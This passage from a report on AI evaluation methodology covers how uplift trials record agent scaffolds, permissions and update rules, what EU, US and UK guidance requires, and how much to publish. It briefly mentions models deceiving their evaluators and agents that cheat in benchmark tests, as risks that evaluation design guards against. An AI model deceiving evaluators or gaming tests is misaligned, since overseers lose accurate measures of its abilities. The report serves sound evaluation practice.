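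Vaccaro allows this kind of flexibility through staged plans. For example, researchers could write that they will give an agent more context if its accuracy in a pilot is below 20%. There is also a precedent in the SPIRIT-AI guidelines for protocols of medical AI trials, which require a plan for handling new versions of the model, according to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*.

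A rule can't help with a change that nobody notices, so the team still needs version logs and regular test tasks. The rule may also turn out to be bad, for instance if it keeps a broken agent in use for a month. The team can then depart from the rule if they explain why and also report the result under the original rule.

### What official texts require

The most direct official text on scaffolds and tools is the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Its safety chapter requires companies that sign it to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation in their model evaluations. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the elicitation methods must reduce the risk of underestimating the model and of the model deceiving its evaluators. They must also match what potential misusers could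 do and how the developer expects people to use the model. The examples of what evaluators can adapt include scaffolding, tools, computing time, fine-tuning and prompts.

The code therefore doesn't prescribe a particular scaffold or list of permissions. A company that sells its model as a coding agent but tests it only as a chatbot would struggle to argue that the test matches the expected use. The two matching requirements may also call for different configurations, because someone misusing the model might have a better scaffold than an ordinary customer.

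Only a few companies have these duties. The European Commission says the safety chapter is relevant only to providers of the most advanced models, which the AI Act classes as posing systemic risk. Signing the code is voluntary, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) says providers can show compliance with the Act in other ways. The Act's rules for these models took effect in August 2025, with enforcement due to start a year later. The code doesn't bind a university team running an uplift trial on someone else's model.

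US guidance on the subject is voluntary. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, introduces a draft that covers automated tests of language models and agents but not trials with people. NIST took comments on the draft until March 31, 2026. In separate advice on agents that cheat in tests, NIST suggests that evaluators and benchmark designers standardize what an agent may and may not do in each benchmark. This would make scores easier to compare.

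The UK government's AI Security Institute has issued guidelines on elicitation. *STREAM (ChemBio)* lists them among recent proposals that each cover part of the evaluation process. Guidance from an international network of government AI institutes, NAAIMES (2026), excludes agent evaluations from its scope, although many of its practices apply to them. For scaffolds and sandboxes, it refers readers to the US draft and a METR protocol, among other documents. None of this guidance requires uplift researchers to record the tools they gave participants.

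### A completed configuration record

Researchers can write such a record themselves in a page or two. The one below is for an imaginary trial in which 180 adults who have never programmed try to turn a town library's lending figures into a web page with charts. Sixty have only the internet, 60 also have an agent that can't run code, and 60 have the same agent with code execution. The record describes the last group, and all product names are invented.

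| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model identifier | Larch 3, snapshot of September 14, 2026, used through the developer's API from October 5 to November 27 |
| Model settings | Medium reasoning effort, everything else at its default |
| Scaffold | Heron 2.4.1, an open-source coding agent, with automatic updates off and an archived copy of the code |
| System prompt | Heron's default, with the full text attached |
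| Run code | Yes, in a sandbox |
| Read and edit files | Project folder only |
| Delete files | Project folder only, after approval |
| Install software | From one public software library, after approval |
| Search the web and open pages | Yes |
| Internet access for programs the agent runs | Only to install software |
| Outside services | None |
| Start other agents | No |
| Approval rule | The agent waits for consent before deleting or installing anything. Other permitted actions run automatically, and participants can't change this. |
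| Safeguards | The developer's usual refusal training and filters. Participants who meet a refusal stay in the analysis. |
| Budgets | One four-hour session and 2 million tokens per person |
| Training | The same 30-minute lesson on using AI for all three groups |
| Pilot history | 100 runs each of two scaffolds, without people and on other tasks. The team chose the scaffold that scored higher. |
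| Update rule | Only repairs of faults that stop the agent from working, made in both agent groups on the following Monday. The main analysis includes everyone. |
| Logs | Every prompt, reply, tool request, approval and refusal, with the time and version identifiers |
| What participants used | The agent ran code for 52 of 60 people. Four reached the token limit and three met a refusal. The team made one repair, on October 26. |

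The team would register every row except the last before recruiting anyone, then fill in the last row from the logs. Web search and internet access for programs need separate rows because an agent can have one without the other. The pilot history shows that the team looked for a strong scaffold but tried only two, so a reader interested in uplift under the best configuration might reasonably ask for a wider search.

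The final row shows that the agent never ran code for eight people. They still count in the main comparison, which measures the effect of offering code execution. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* suggests defining compliance by how often participants use the assigned AI, for example on more than 80% of tasks. In studies of agents, researchers also have to count the agent's tool calls, because a participant can use the agent often without it ever calling the tool under study.

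### Which published trials could supply this information

The paper on the Active Site laboratory trial reports the model families, safeguards, session times and training, but omits most of the permissions, including those for code execution. The Scale AI study has a similar gap.

The smaller experiments on particular settings come closer to a complete record. Tang and colleagues could probably fill in most of it, and Yan could fully describe the approval rules.

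The developers in METR's first developer trial chose their own tools, so a single record can't describe what they all used. A study of present use needs one record per participant, taken from logs, and a summary of how many people had each product, version and permission. Readers who know only that most people used a particular editor can't tell whether those people let the agent run commands.

### How much to publish

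One argument for full disclosure is that outsiders have found errors that the original researchers missed. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* cites research that found significant coding errors in about a quarter of articles in fields that require authors to share data and code. When other researchers reanalyzed social and behavioral studies, 74% of the reanalyses reached the same broad conclusion, but only 34% closely matched the original numbers. Developers also have a commercial interest in how safe or useful their models appear, which is a reason not to rely on their summaries alone.

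Researchers have good reasons to withhold some details. A prompt that gets dangerous help from a model, or a working method for getting around a filter, is useful to people who want to misuse the model. Transcripts from a biology trial may contain hazardous advice, and any transcript may identify a participant. Companies also treat some scaffolds and prompts as trade secrets. *STREAM (ChemBio)* accepts security and commercial reasons for leaving details out of a public report.

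Most rows of the record reveal little sensitive information. An attacker would gain almost nothing from learning that an agent could run code, had 2 million tokens and asked before installing software, but these facts would help readers judge whether the study understated uplift. The security argument for withholding details is much stronger for prompts, transcripts and bypass methods, and the commercial argument is much stronger for the scaffold's code. Even then, a company can usually publish the scaffold's version and a general description of what it does. In a very sensitive trial, the name of a specialist tool might give an attacker a clue, so the researchers could replace it with a broad category.

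*STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends giving the withheld details to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, and printing that party's statement in the report. The standard also lets a developer share a preregistered plan for interpreting the results with a credible outsider instead of making it public. A team could thus fix its configuration and update rule in advance without publishing anything hazardous.

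This arrangement doesn't fit the four levels of openness well. Each of the first three levels builds on the one before, so a study that can't share its transcripts doesn't fully reach the second level, and a reviewer's private check can't raise it to the third. Under the principles, a study may withhold material for privacy or confidentiality, but its claims should then be weaker. That seems right if the reviewer only read a summary. But if the reviewer compared the configuration record with the raw logs and reran the analysis, the review has served much of the third level's purpose, and the study deserves more confidence than one that only describes its methods.

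A useful reviewer's statement would list what the reviewer saw, confirm that the permissions in the logs match the published record, and report whether the pilots included a configuration with higher uplift. A statement such as "We reviewed the study and found it appropriate" gives readers very little information. The reviewer also has to be free to state that the record was wrong, which is harder if the developer chose the reviewer and can veto the text.

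Some developers will already be working with outsiders who could check the preregistered configuration. The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* requires signatories to have independent external evaluators test their models, though they can claim an exemption if a model is similarly safe to one already shown to comply or if they can't find a qualified evaluator. An academic team has no such arrangement by default. It would need to find a reviewer before the trial begins, because the reviewer needs a copy of the configuration that predates the results.
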